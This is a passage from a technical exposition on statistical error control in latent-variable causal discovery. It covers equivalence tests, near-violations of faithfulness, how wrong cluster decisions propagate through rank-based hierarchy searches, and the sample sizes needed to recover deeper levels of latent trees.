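An *equivalence test* combines a threshold with an error rate. The researcher chooses a bound ρ* and tests the null hypothesis that the true ρ₂ is *at least* ρ*. Rejecting this hypothesis is evidence that any departure from rank 1 is smaller than ρ*. A cluster now requires a rejection, so the size of the test limits false merges. A Bonferroni correction then reduces false merges further. At a level of 5%/66 per pair, the chance that any pair with a departure of ρ* or more passes is at most 5%.

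The equivalence test uses the same statistic T but compares it with a low percentile of T's distribution when ρ₂ = ρ*. In the hard version of the running example (a = 0.4, g = 0.9, N = 2,000, partners X2 and X5), an ordinary 5% test passes about 95% of true sibling pairs but also passes {X1, X4} about 65% of the time. If ρ* equals the true ρ₂ of {X1, X4}, 0.035, a 5% equivalence test passes that pair only 5% of the time and true siblings about 17% of the time. Unlike the ordinary test, the equivalence test leaves nearly all pairs ungrouped when data are scarce, which makes the lack of data visible.

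With enough data, the two tests agree. Suppose that a researcher wants each true sibling pair to pass 95% of the time and the chance of any false merge to be at most 5% across 66 pairs. In the test against ten variables, this requires

−(N − 7.5) · ln(1 − ρ*²) ≈ 42, or roughly N = 42/ρ*².

For ρ* = 0.1, protecting the whole first round requires about 4,200 samples. This is around 2.7 times the roughly 1,600 needed to reach 80% power for one pair.

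Running both tests gives three possible results: the pair is close enough to count as siblings, the pair has different parents, or the data are inconclusive. Zhang and Spirtes do something similar in graphs without latent variables. Their modified search tests whether certain correlations are at least as large as a fixed bound, and returns "no conclusion" if one appears smaller. The search gives fewer answers but needs a weaker assumption than strong faithfulness. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) develops this approach under even weaker assumptions while keeping uniform consistency.

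### Why no sample size is enough for every model

No choice of level gives a search an error guarantee that holds for all models at once. The proof by Robins and colleagues rests on near-cancellation. In one of their examples, Z is an unmeasured common cause of smoking X and disease Y:

X = aZ + noise, and Y = bX + cZ + noise.

The variables have variance 1, so the covariance of X and Y is b + ac. With a = 0.9, b = 0.72 and c = −0.8, it is exactly zero, even though smoking has a large effect. Faithfulness excludes this case but allows b = 0.73. The correlation is then 0.01, and an ordinary test needs about 78,000 samples for 80% power. With far fewer samples, the test will usually not reject, and the search will conclude that smoking has no effect. For any sample size, some value of b gives a large effect and a correlation too small to detect.

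This is why the search can be pointwise consistent but not uniformly consistent. The theorem covers every kind of test, including Bayesian tests and scores such as BIC, so changing the level can't help. Robins and colleagues also show that measuring more variables doesn't help for linear models with normal data. Uniformly consistent tests for associations do exist, so the difficulty is in inferring the graph from a tiny association.

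Their Bayesian analysis is less pessimistic. If the prior over the coefficients is smooth and stays fixed as N grows, the probability of the region where the test fails shrinks to zero. At realistic sample sizes, how reassuring this is depends on how much of the parameter space lies close to a cancellation.

### How common near-violations are

Uhler and colleagues measured this region for graphs without latent variables. They drew each coefficient uniformly from −1 to 1 and calculated how often at least one partial correlation that the graph does not force to zero was smaller than λ. For sparse random graphs with ten variables and an average of two neighbors per variable, the share was nearly 1 for λ = 0.1, about 0.9 for λ = 0.01 and about 0.7 for λ = 0.001. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.001 with 80% power takes almost eight million samples. The surfaces of exact violations have no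 volume, but they are numerous and curved, and the points within λ of them fill much of the space.

For a tree with p variables, the share is provably at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p − 1). With 100 variables and λ = 0.007, about the size of the sampling error with 20,000 samples, the bound is about 50%. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024) reports that later work on neural causal discovery with nonlinear models confirmed these results.

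These figures depend on the uniform distribution. When Uhler and colleagues excluded coefficients near zero, the share fell sharply for trees but hardly changed for graphs with many routes between the same variables, where large effects can still cancel.

### From partial correlations to ranks

Testing whether a partial correlation is zero is a special case of testing rank. The partial correlation of X and Y given a set C of observed variables is zero exactly when the cross-covariance block between {X} ∪ C and {Y} ∪ C has rank |C|, the number of variables in C. Since C is on both sides, |C| of the canonical correlations equal 1, and the remaining one is the absolute value of the partial correlation. The first phase of RLCD runs tests of this type, so the near-violations that Uhler and colleagues counted apply to it directly when there are no latent variables.

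Their volumes don't apply to blocks with no variable in common, such as those that reveal latent parents. For the running example, however, the calculation is easy. If a and g are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that ρ₂ against {X2, X5} is smaller than t is

√t · arccos(√t) / √(1 − t).

This gives 42% for t = 0.1, 15% for t = 0.01 and 5% for t = 0.001. The region shrinks only with the square root of t, because ρ₂ depends on the square of a. Large coefficients are also less of a safeguard than in an observed tree, because a large a helps but a large g hurts.

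Ranks are also vulnerable to cancellation when more than one route connects the variables. Suppose that two independent latent variables influence four observed variables of variance 1, with coefficients (0.6, 0.5), (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.6). The cross-covariance matrix between the first two observed variables and the last two has determinant 0.60 · 0.48 − 0.54² = −0.0036. Its rank is 2, but the second canonical correlation is only about 0.0075, so a test needs around 140,000 samples to detect it with 80% power. A search with fewer samples would probably miss one of the latent variables, even though every coefficient is at least 0.4.

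Simulations by Dong and colleagues fit this pattern. With 10,000 samples and coefficients drawn from between −10 and 10, RLCD's average F1 score for the edges was 0.98 on latent trees and 0.80 on general latent graphs. General graphs are harder in other ways, so cancellation may explain only part of the difference.

A rank test of {X1, X4} against all the other variables goes wrong only if *every* tetrad with those two variables is near zero. *Causal Structure Discovery between Clusters of Nodes Induced by Latent Factors* (2022) makes this argument for its own version of faithfulness, where the problematic region is an intersection of near-zero regions and so is smaller than any one of them. But the search has to get many pairs right, and the problematic regions for different pairs add up.

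Nobody appears to have proved how large the combined region is for latent hierarchies. Spirtes left open in 2013 whether near-violations of rank faithfulness are common. The proof by Zhang and Spirtes that strong faithfulness restores uniform consistency probably carries over to latent hierarchies, because it requires only a finite number of possible tests, each uniformly consistent, and a minimum size for every departure. However, Huang and colleagues and Dong and colleagues prove only asymptotic guarantees for their searches.

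Even a perfect test would leave some ambiguity, because the rank constraint for a cluster still holds if one of the measured variables is a parent of the latent variable instead of its child (*Nonlinearity, Feedback and Uniform Consistency in Causal Structural Learning*, 2023).

### A procedure for setting the level

1. **Name the smallest departure worth detecting.** It is easiest to start from the graph. A researcher might decide that two latent parents with a correlation of 0.9 should count as different, while more similar ones may be merged. In the running example that means g² = 0.9. For a = 0.8, ρ₂ against all ten variables is then about 0.20, but for a = 0.4 it is only 0.026.

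2. **Compute N.** With the requirement above, which covers all 66 pairs, the first case needs about 1,050 samples and the second about 61,000. If the available sample is much smaller, the researcher can accept a larger ρ*, find better measurements or report some pairs as undecided. A stricter level would make the shortage worse.

3. **Simulate the whole search.** The formula covers one round and ignores the dependence between tests. The researcher should generate perhaps 1,000 datasets of the real size from a plausible hierarchy with departures at the chosen bound, and run the complete search on each at several levels. The useful results are the shares of runs with a false merge, a false split and the correct graph. The simulated data should have the same rounding, heavy tails and repeated measurements as the real data. Because the true hierarchy is unknown, it makes sense to repeat the exercise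 with two or three others, and to fix the level before looking at the real results.

4. **Report results over a range of levels.** *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which examines whether the internal representations of different neural networks become more alike, repeats its analysis at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 and reaches the same conclusions each time. In *Separation-based causal discovery for extremes* (2025), the estimated graph of a river network becomes steadily sparser as the level falls.

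For a hierarchy search, the range of significance levels should extend well above 5%. A pair that passes at 5% also passes at every lower level, so a false merge at 5% will look stable down to 0.01%, and only a higher level can split it. In the first round at k = 1, clusters can only split as the level rises, so the researcher can draw all the results as one tree and mark the level at which each cluster splits. If a cluster of six splits into two groups of three at 12%, readers should know that before they interpret the cluster as one trait.

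## How a wrong decision spreads up the hierarchy

In a hierarchy search, the result of one test determines which tests come next and which variables they compare. A wrong decision in the first round can therefore change the meaning of a later test, even if that test is statistically correct.

### Where results become inputs

The algorithm in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* has three phases. The first builds clusters from the bottom up. It keeps an *active set*, which lists the variables that still need a parent:

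1. Put all observed variables in the active set and set k = 1.
2. Choose some latent variables in the active set, possibly none, and replace them with their children for the next round of tests (*unfolding*).
3. Test each group of k + 1 variables against the rest. Wherever a latent variable appears, use its surrogates.
4. After trying all groups, merge the ones that passed and overlap. Give each cluster as many latent parents as its estimated rank.
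5. Replace the clusters with their new parents in the active set, reset k to 1 and go back to step 2.
6. If no group passed with any choice in step 2, raise k by one. When no more clusters turn up, connect the remaining members of the active set in a chain.

The pseudocode also allows larger groups in step 3, but the examples below use only groups of k + 1, the size counted in the paper's running-time bound.

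The refinement phase then goes through the latent parents one set at a time. It deletes each set together with its parents and repeats the cluster search on the set's children, siblings and grandparents. Finally, the edge phase tests whether connected latent variables need an edge between them, and finds the direction of some edges.

All of these decisions depend on earlier ones:

| Decision | Earlier results it uses |
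|---|---|
| Whether a group passes | The active set, which supplies both sides of the block |
| Whether latent variables form a group | The clusters below them, which supply the surrogates |
| How many parents a cluster has | The search at every smaller k |
| How to refine a cluster | Its children, siblings and grandparents in the current graph |
| Whether an edge stays | The children of other latent variables, and the number of latents in each parent set |

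The search is most vulnerable where it relies on surrogates. A test on surrogates gives the rank for the latent variables only if those latents separate their surrogates from all other observed variables. The search takes the surrogates from the graph it has built so far and does not check this condition again. If a cluster contains a variable that doesn't belong there, the rank test is still valid for the observed variables in the block, but the search draws the wrong conclusion about the latent ones.

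### X4 joins the wrong family

Suppose that in the running example, {X1, X4} and {X2, X4} wrongly pass. Usually {X4, X5} and {X4, X6} pass as well, since X4 is a sibling of X5 and X6. The groups overlap, so the search puts X1 to X6 under a single parent, M. The active set is now M, L3 and L4.

In the next round, the search unfolds M and tests {L3, L4} against X1 to X6. L0 separates the two sides, so the rank is 1 and the search correctly makes L0 the parent of L3 and L4. The last step connects M to L0. The wrong decision doesn't affect any test that keeps X1 to X6 on the same side, because the result doesn't depend on whether they have one parent or two.

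L0 now has three neighbors instead of the four that the identifiability conditions require. Huang, Low and colleagues (2022) note in their *Appendix for "Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints"* that one neighbor fewer is often enough to find a latent variable. But the edge phase needs the fourth, because checking whether L0 separates L3 from L4 requires two more neighbors of L0, one for each side of the block, and only M is left.

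The search can still try M as the separator, dividing the children of M between the two sides. If X1 to X3 join the children of L3, and X4 to X6 join those of L4, all 36 entries of the resulting block are a²g², so its rank is 1. If X1 to X6 really had one parent, the entries between X1–X3 and X4–X6 would be a² and the rank would be 2. The search therefore wrongly concludes that M separates L3 from L4, when L0 does. If it represents L0 by the children of L4, it also uses the same block to remove the edge between L3 and L0. M may then replace L0 in the final graph. Otherwise, the final graph has three branches instead of the true graph's four.

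X4 can also move alone, if {X4, X5} and {X4, X6} both wrongly fail. This takes more errors at once, so it should be rarer. L1 then has the surrogates X1 to X4, and L2 has only X5 and X6. The search can split the four latent variables into pairs in three ways:

| Split | Rank with correct clusters | Rank with X4 under L1 |
|---|---|---|
| {L1, L2} against {L3, L4} | 1 | 1 |
| {L1, L3} against {L2, L4} | 1 | 2 |
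| {L1, L4} against {L2, L3} | 1 | 2 |

In the last two splits, X4 is on the opposite side from its true siblings, X5 and X6, which adds a second dimension to the block. If the tests detect the second dimension, only the first split passes. The search then assigns one parent to L1 and L2 and another to L3 and L4, and connects the two parents, so misplacing X4 has created a level that doesn't exist.

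This graph gets worse as the tests gain power. With a = 0.4, g = 0.9 and N = 2,000, the tests would usually miss the extra rank, and all four latent variables would correctly end up under L0, with only X4 in the wrong place.

### X3 loses its family

If {X1, X2} passes but {X1, X3} and {X2, X3} wrongly fail, L1 gets only X1 and X2 as children, and X3 stays in the active set with L1, L2, L3 and L4.

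The second round mostly repairs the damage. The block of {L1, X3} against the other variables has true rank 1 because the real L1 separates X1, X2 and X3 from everything else. This block leaves out the comparisons among X1, X2 and X3, so it can pass the rank test even though two of the pairs failed. If it does, the search gives L1 and X3 a new common parent. L2, L3 and L4 also pass in pairs, so the search makes L0 their parent and then connects the two new latents.

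The final graph has one latent variable too many and places X3 one level too high, but is otherwise correct. A false split is usually less harmful than a false merge because the separated variables stay in the active set, where later tests can still find their relatives. After a false merge, the search normally continues to treat the two families as one.

### One parent becomes two

The damage is greater if all three pairs fail. X1, X2 and X3 then remain in the active set without a parent. L2, L3 and L4 still get L0 as their parent, because the search resets k to 1 after finding the lower clusters. The active set is now X1, X2, X3 and L0.

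The search then raises k to 2 and unfolds L0. One test, which compares {X1, X2, X3} with the other nine variables, can still recover L1. The true rank is 1, and if the estimate is also 1, the three variables get a single parent. But this block contains much of the same data as the failed pairs. If a persistent problem such as rounding caused those failures, the estimate will probably be too high.

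With L0 unfolded, there are six variables: X1, X2, X3, L2, L3 and L4. The search can split them into two groups of three in ten ways. L0 and L1 together separate the two groups in every split, so the true rank is at most 2. If all ten splits pass with an estimated rank of 2, the groups overlap and the search merges all six variables into one cluster with two latent parents.

These two parents replace L0 and L1, but each is connected to all six children. That makes twelve edges where the true graph has seven, and it merges the top two levels into one. The graph still has the correct number of latent variables, five, and the clusters under L2, L3 and L4 are also correct.

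This mistake breaks a condition that is explicit in later methods. For RLCD, Dong and colleagues prove that a low rank at k identifies a set of k latent variables if, among other conditions, the search has already found all the smaller sets. Resetting k to 1 is meant to ensure this, but it can't help if the tests at k = 1 gave the wrong result.

A wrong count can also cause errors in the edge phase. Suppose L1 had four observed children and the search had assigned them two parents instead of one. To check whether these parents separate L2 from L3, the search would put two of the children on each side. The resulting block has rank 2. With one parent, the search would treat this as full rank and conclude that L1 does not separate L2 from L3. With two parents, full rank would be 3, so the search would take rank 2 as evidence that the parents do separate L2 from L3.

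### Why the refinement phase doesn't help

Huang and colleagues designed the refinement phase for a problem that occurs even with perfect tests, not to correct such errors. The first phase is greedy and forms a cluster as soon as a group passes, although the variables that would reveal the correct grouping may not be in the active set yet.

In an example from Huang and colleagues, three observed variables have three different latent parents. Two latent variables are enough to separate the three from all the others, so the group passes the rank test at k = 2 and the search assigns it two parents. If the search had already found certain other latent variables, it would have correctly placed one of the three with them. Huang and colleagues call such a group a *bond set* and prove that bond sets are the only cause of wrong clusters when all the ranks are correct. The search has found the missing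 latent variables by the refinement phase, so repeating the cluster search with them gives the correct clusters.

Statistical errors, by contrast, can recur in the refinement phase because the data have not changed. In the case where X1 to X6 have the single parent M, the refinement phase deletes M and L0 and searches again among X1 to X6, L3 and L4. It tests {X1, X4} against the rest, replacing L3 and L4 with their surrogates, X7 to X12. This is the same 2-by-10 block as in the first round, so the statistic and p-value are the same, and {X1, X4} passes again at the same significance level. The false split of X3 also comes back, because {X1, X3} and {X2, X3} fail again.

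The phase can even add errors. It tests mixed groups, such as X1 with L2, that the first phase may have skipped, and each test could produce a false merge. It also has to resolve contradictions that, according to the appendix, the first phase ignores. The proof that it can resolve them assumes correct ranks.

### Order of the tests

The order of the tests can affect the result only if some tests are wrong. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) shows this effect for the PC algorithm. PC starts with an edge between every two observed variables. It deletes an edge if the two variables are independent given some of their current neighbors.

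In their example, one wrong test result leads PC to make two mistakes. Call four of the variables P, Q, R and S. Q and S are independent given P and R, so PC should remove the edge between Q and S. But suppose PC has already wrongly deleted the edge between R and S. R is then no longer a neighbor of S, and P is not a neighbor of Q. Since neither Q nor S has both P and R as neighbors, PC never runs the test that would have removed the edge between Q and S. If it had considered Q and S first, it would have made only one mistake.

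The effect can be substantial in large graphs. Colombo and Maathuis applied PC to the activity of 5,361 yeast genes in only 63 samples, using 25 random orderings of the genes. Each run found roughly 5,000 edges. About 1,500 edges appeared in every run, while about 2,000 appeared in at most half of the runs.

Their modified version, PC-stable, updates the lists of neighbors only at the end of each round, so the set of edges no longer depends on the order. The wrong deletion in the example remains, but it doesn't cause a second error. The hierarchy search has a similar safeguard in step 4, where it tries all groups before merging any.

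The choice of which latents to unfold is not protected in this way, because the search stops at the first choice that produces a cluster. Suppose X4 alone has moved to L1. If the search tests the four latents as they are, it may create the false level described above and move on. If it unfolds L1 first, it also tests {X4, L2} against the rest. This group has true rank 1 and usually passes, which contradicts the position of X4 under L1. The data contain evidence of the mistake in both cases, but the search finds it in this phase only if it unfolds L1 first. In RLCD, the order of the variables can also affect which of them the algorithm later examines for latent parents, because it begins with the edge deletions of the original PC algorithm.

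Making decisions in a good order can also limit how far a mistake spreads. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) measures this for a search that decides the directions of arrows one at a time. Whenever the search made its first mistake, the experiment continued with two copies, one with the mistake and one with that arrow corrected. If the mistake caused no further errors, the corrected copy should end up with exactly one more correct arrow. The actual differences were close to one, which the paper attributes to processing pairs without common neighbors first. The same experiment would work for a simulated hierarchy, by correcting the first wrong cluster in one copy, letting both copies finish and comparing their upper levels.

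### Tests that fail together

The tests all use the same sample covariance matrix, so they are not independent, and multiplying their individual success rates does not give the chance of a correct graph. Some tests, as in the refinement phase, repeat an earlier test on exactly the same block, which adds no evidence.

Tests on different blocks can also be strongly related. If X1 has an unusual correlation with X10 in the sample, this affects the tests on both {X1, X2} and {X1, X3}. The differences X1 − X2 and X1 − X3 share the noise of X1, so their sample covariances with X10 have a correlation of exactly 0.5, whatever the values of a and g. Two tests of these covariances at the 5% level would both wrongly reject about 0.9% of the time, compared with 0.25% if they were independent.

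One wrong pass among the nine mixed pairs of L1 and L2 is enough to cause a false merge. Multiplying the tests' probabilities of being correct, as if the tests were independent, overstates this risk. For example, a simplified test of {X1, X4} might only check whether X1 − X4 correlates with (X2 + X3) − (X5 + X6), with similar tests for the other eight pairs. With a = 0.4 and g = 0.9, the estimates for any two pairs have a correlation of about 0.54. If each test has 80% power, the chance of at least one wrong pass is about 58%, compared with 87% if the tests were independent and 20% if they always agreed.

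Because errors cluster, a run with no errors and a run with many errors are both more likely than they would be if errors were independent.

Adding error rates is safer, because the chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the individual chances, however the tests depend on each other. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) uses this approach for a two-stage procedure whose second stage treats the sets estimated in the first as fixed. Its bound is the sum of α/2 for false positives in the first stage, α/2 for those in the second, and the probability that the first stage misses something. The researcher chooses α, but the last term depends on the first stage's power.

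The same reasoning works for a hierarchy search. A wrong graph requires a first mistake, and until then the search runs only tests that it would also run if every decision were correct. We can therefore bound the probability of a wrong graph by adding up the error rates of those tests, without tracing every possible chain of later errors. With many tests, however, the sum can easily exceed 100%, and the bound is then uninformative.

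### How often the whole search succeeds

Huang and colleagues tested the complete algorithm on simulated data with 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 samples. They used trees, *measurement models* (in which every latent variable has its own observed children) and general hierarchies (in which several routes can connect two variables). Coefficients had absolute values between 0.5 and 5. The noise was either normal, with a variance between 1 and 5, or uniform between −2 and 2.

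These coefficients are strong, so the measured variables are much less noisy than survey questions usually are. If every coefficient in the running example were 2.75, the middle of the range, and every noise variance were 3, a would be about 0.99 and g about 0.94. The second canonical correlation for {X1, X4} against {X2, X5} would be about 0.88, and about ten samples would be enough to detect it with 80% power.

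The table shows the share of true clusters that each method recovered exactly. The first number in each cell covers only clusters of observed variables, and the second covers clusters at all levels. GIN is the 2020 independence-based method of Xie and colleagues.

| Graphs and N | Rank search, normal noise | Rank search, uniform noise | GIN, normal noise | GIN, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
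| General, 2,000 | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.35 / 0.26 | 0.45 / 0.34 |
| General, 5,000 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.87 / 0.71 | 0.40 / 0.28 | 0.46 / 0.35 |
| General, 10,000 | 0.86 / 0.73 | 0.88 / 0.76 | 0.44 / 0.35 | 0.52 / 0.39 |
| Trees, 2,000 | 0.89 / 0.79 | 0.93 / 0.83 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.79 / 0.57 |
| Trees, 5,000 | 1.00 / 0.83 | 1.00 / 0.85 | 0.23 / 0.17 | 0.99 / 0.72 |
| Trees, 10,000 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.50 / 0.36 | 0.95 / 0.69 |

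On measurement models, the rank search recovered 92% of the clusters with 2,000 samples and normal noise, and all of them with 5,000 or more. GIN found 30%, 70% and 70% with normal noise, but 87%, 100% and 100% with uniform noise, which fits its reliance on non-normal data. On general hierarchies, FOFC and the tree-building method CLRG both did worse than the rank search. FOFC, which looks for clusters with a single latent parent, recovered at most 29% of the bottom clusters, and CLRG recovered none.

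For general hierarchies, the lower scores at all levels may be due to errors spreading upward from the bottom clusters, or to the upper clusters being harder to find even when everything below them is correct. For trees with 5,000 samples, the search recovered every bottom cluster but only 83% of all clusters (85% with uniform noise), so at least some upper-level errors did not come from wrong bottom clusters.

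The overall figure makes the upper levels look better than they were. The tree in the paper has eight clusters of observed variables and three clusters of latent ones. With all eight bottom clusters correct, an overall score of 0.83 means that the search found only about 1.1 of the three upper clusters on average. The same calculation gives about 1.6 with 2,000 samples and 1.8 with 10,000. With uniform noise, the figures also lie between 1.3 and 1.8. (GIN's overall scores on trees are always about 8/11 of its bottom scores, as expected for a method that finds none of the upper clusters.)

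The search found roughly half of the upper clusters, and five times as much data made little difference. Testing at a fixed significance level could cause this, because the rate of wrong rejections doesn't fall as N grows. Problems in how the search handles contradictions could also cause it. We can't tell from the averages which was the cause. The small differences between sample sizes may be chance, since the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.16 at 5,000 samples.

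Graphs are much harder to recover from smaller samples. Dong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Score-based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Causal Models*, simulated graphs with about 20 variables, five of them latent. RLCD's F1 score for the edges was 0.33 with 100 samples and 0.76 with 1,000, while GIN's rose from 0.27 to 0.47. The paper suggests that low power and inaccurate null distributions make error propagation worse in small samples. Its own method, which compares whole graphs by how well they fit, scored 0.60 with 100 samples. However, *From Guess2Graph* (2025) points out that early mistakes can spread in score-based searches too.

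Huang and colleagues acknowledge that performance is difficult to measure for hierarchies. Their cluster scores treat a cluster with one wrong member the same as one that the search missed completely, which can hide large differences in severity. In the running example, the lost X3 and the doubled parent both give a bottom score of 0.75, although the first error adds one superfluous latent variable and the second fuses the top two levels.

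Superfluous latents don't lower the cluster scores, which only count how many of the true clusters the search found. They may not affect the paper's third measure either. That measure is the share of entries that differ between the true and estimated tables of edges, excluding pairs of observed variables. If the estimated graph has too many latents, the comparison uses only the subset that best matches the true ones.

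Most entries in these tables are zero, so even a useless graph gets a low error. For the tree, a graph with no edges would differ in about 10% of the entries if the table records each edge in both directions, and in about 5% otherwise. With 2,000 samples, CLRG had an error of 10% on trees and recovered no clusters.

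## How many samples each level needs

The upper levels of a hierarchy are harder to recover than the lower ones, even if the search got every lower level right. Correlations in a tree multiply along each path, so observed variables many steps apart are only weakly correlated. Tests of the upper levels compare these distant variables, so they have to detect differences between small correlations.

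### A deeper binary tree

Take a tree in which every latent variable has two children, every variable has variance 1, and every edge has the same correlation g, including the edges to the observed variables. A tree with h levels of edges has 2^h observed variables. The root has four grandchildren, V1 to V4. V1 and V2 share one parent, and V3 and V4 share the other.

To get the top of the tree right, a search has to pair these four correctly. The block of {V1, V2} against {V3, V4} has rank 1, while {V1, V3} against {V2, V4} has rank 2. If a test misses the second dimension, the search may accept the wrong pairing. (Latent variables in a binary tree have at most three neighbors, one fewer than Huang and colleagues require, but pairing four variables needs only this test.)

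With two levels, V1 to V4 are observed. In a deeper tree they are latent, and the simplest surrogate for each is a single observed descendant. The correlation is then g^(2h−2) between the surrogates of V1 and V2, and g^(2h) between those of V1 and V3. The table gives both correlations and the number of samples that a rank test at the 5% level needs to reject the wrong pairing with 80% power.

| Levels | Correlations, g = 0.9 | Samples, g = 0.9 | Correlations, g = 0.7 | Samples, g = 0.7 |
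|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 and 0.66 | 39 | 0.49 and 0.24 | 72 |
| 3 | 0.66 and 0.53 | 110 | 0.24 and 0.12 | 410 |
| 4 | 0.53 and 0.43 | 250 | 0.12 and 0.058 | 1,900 |

In deep trees, each additional level multiplies the required sample by about 1/g⁴, which is 1.5 for g = 0.9 and 4.2 for g = 0.7. With ten levels, the test needs about 7,400 samples for g = 0.9 and 11 million for g = 0.7.

The search by Huang and colleagues missed about half of the upper clusters in simulated trees. Shrinking correlations probably don't explain this, because the trees' edges were strong and even the smallest sample, 2,000, was far larger than a shallow tree with such edges should need.

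### Distances that add up along a path

Choi, Tan and colleagues (2010), in *Learning Latent Tree Graphical Models*, turn the products into sums. For normal variables, they define the *information distance* between two variables as minus the logarithm of the absolute value of their correlation. Distances then add up along a path, and an algorithm called recursive grouping uses them to build the tree from the bottom:

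1. For every two variables i and j, compute the difference between their distances to a third variable k, d(i,k) − d(j,k).
2. If the difference is the same for every k, make i and j siblings. (This is the proportional-rows condition again, because a constant ratio of correlations is a constant difference of logarithms.)
3. Give them a new latent parent, whose distance from i is half of d(i,j) + d(i,k) − d(j,k).
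4. Replace the siblings by their parent and repeat.

Long distances estimated from real data are unreliable. If r is the true correlation, the standard error of the estimated distance is about (1 − r²)/(r√N). Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 360 samples for r = 0.43 and about 30,000 for r = 0.058. Choi and colleagues therefore ignore distances above a threshold, and accept two variables as siblings if the differences in step 2 vary by less than a second threshold.

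Their theorem limits the *effective depth*, which is the largest number of steps from any latent variable to its nearest observed variable. If the effective depth stays fixed as the number m of observed variables grows, suitable thresholds exist for which the probability of a wrong tree is at most η once

N > C · ln(m / ∛η).

The probability of a large error in any one distance falls exponentially with N, and the proof adds up these probabilities over all the comparisons. The cube root comes from the number of triples of variables, which is about m³. Doubling the number of variables adds only a constant to the required sample size.

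The condition excludes the binary tree above, where the root is h steps from the nearest observed variable. It holds if the upper latent variables have observed children, as in a hidden Markov model, where each latent variable in a chain has one observed child. The theorem doesn't give a value for C.

Choi and colleagues prove the same result for a second algorithm, Chow–Liu recursive grouping (CLRG). CLRG first connects the observed variables into the tree with the smallest total distance, where each latent variable has in effect collapsed into its nearest observed variable. It then runs recursive grouping separately on each branching point and its neighbors to restore the latent variables. The guarantee is little help in predicting performance at a particular sample size, as CLRG's failure in the simulations by Huang and colleagues shows.

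### How estimation error grows from layer to layer

Step 3 uses estimated distances to compute a new latent variable's distances, so errors in one layer enter the next. Zhang and Tan (2021), in *Robustifying Algorithms of Learning Latent Trees with Vector Variables*, drop the limit on effective depth and show that an error can grow by a factor of at most 9/2 per layer. The probability of a given error still falls exponentially with N, but the exponent shrinks by a factor of up to (9/2)², or about 20, per layer, so the sample size in the bound grows by the same factor.

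Starting from the Chow–Liu tree helps because it breaks the problem into small neighborhoods, so fewer estimates build on earlier ones. The table shows how the bounds grow with the diameter D, the number of edges on the longest path. Neighbor joining is an older method from biology that repeatedly joins two close variables. Here it applies only to binary trees.

| Tree | Recursive grouping | CLRG | Neighbor joining |
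|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | (9/2)^D | ln D | ln D |
| Double-binary tree | (9/2)^D | (9/2)^(D/2) | D |
| Full tree, three or more children per latent | (9/2)^D | D | not applicable |

All the entries leave out a common factor that can be much larger than the entries themselves. For scalar variables, it is 1/r², where r is the weakest correlation between any two variables in the tree. In a chain with D = 80 and g = 0.9, this factor is about 21 million, so an entry of ln D doesn't mean that a long chain needs few samples. Zhang and Tan also note that a more careful analysis could reduce the exponential growth in their bounds. They show that (9/2)^D is enough for recursive grouping, but not that it is necessary.

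The same paper makes these methods robust to corrupted data. To estimate a covariance, the robust version multiplies the two variables' values in each sample, discards the products that are largest in absolute value and averages the rest. The number of corrupted values it tolerates grows as √N / ln N, so the share it tolerates shrinks as the sample grows. In simulations on a hidden Markov model with D = 80 and 100 corruptions, robust CLRG had the smallest errors.

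### Quartet tests that abstain

An algorithm can also decline to answer when the data are too weak. Anandkumar, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2011), in *Spectral Methods for Learning Multivariate Latent Tree Structure*, propose a test for pairing four observed variables. If each variable is a single number, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the six covariances, and choose a margin Δ so that every true value probably lies within Δ of its estimate.
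2. For each possible pairing, multiply the two covariances within the pairs after subtracting Δ from each. Multiply two covariances across the pairs after adding Δ to each.
3. If the first product is larger, return that pairing. If this happens for none of the pairings, abstain.

The difference between the two products is a tetrad difference, so returning a pairing amounts to rejecting rank 1 for a 2-by-2 block. As long as the true values lie within the margins, the test never returns a wrong pairing, and it returns no pairing for four children of one latent variable because all three pairings give equal products.

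This reliability requires more samples. Suppose that Δ = 3/√N and the estimates are exact. With g = 0.7, the test needs about 580 samples to pair V1 to V4 correctly in the two-level tree and about 10,000 in the four-level tree. The ordinary rank test needs 72 and 1,900, respectively, for 80% power.

Anandkumar and colleagues build the tree by repeatedly joining the most strongly correlated pair that no quartet test rules out. This order avoids relying on weak long-range correlations. However, a test that abstains doesn't prevent a merge, so the algorithm returns a tree even if every test abstains. Protection against false merges therefore depends on having enough data for the important tests not to abstain.

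Their theorem says how much data that takes. The main term of the bound is

N > 200 k² B t γ_max² / (γ_min⁴ (1 − s)²).

k is the number of dimensions of each latent variable, s is the largest correlation between two latent variables, and γ_max is the largest covariance between observed variables. B measures the scale of the data, and t grows with the logarithm of the number of variables divided by the allowed error probability. The important quantity is γ_min. For every latent variable and any three branches leaving it, there must be one observed variable in each branch so that all three covariances between these variables are at least γ_min.

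The proof first shows how large N must be for Δ to be small compared with both γ_min and the gap between the latent variables. It then shows that the algorithm can build the whole tree from tests that meet this requirement.

For the binary tree, γ_min is g^(2h), so each extra level multiplies the bound by 1/g⁸, which is 2.3 for g = 0.9 and 17 for g = 0.7. The corresponding factors in the power calculation are 1.5 and 4.2. The bound is safe but too pessimistic for planning a study. It also assumes that the observed variables are bounded, which excludes exactly normal data.

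### Short paths in evolutionary trees

Biologists studied this problem first. In phylogenetics, the reconstruction of evolutionary trees, living species are the observed variables and extinct ancestors are the latent ones. Each position in the aligned DNA sequences is a sample.

In *A Few Logs Suffice to Build (Almost) All Trees (I)*, Erdős, Steel and colleagues (1999) derive a minimum sequence length that applies to every method. There are about 2 × 10¹⁴ binary trees for 16 species. If each sequence position has only two possible states, k positions supply 16k bits, so any method needs at least three positions to recover every such tree more than half the time. For n species, the minimum grows as ln n.

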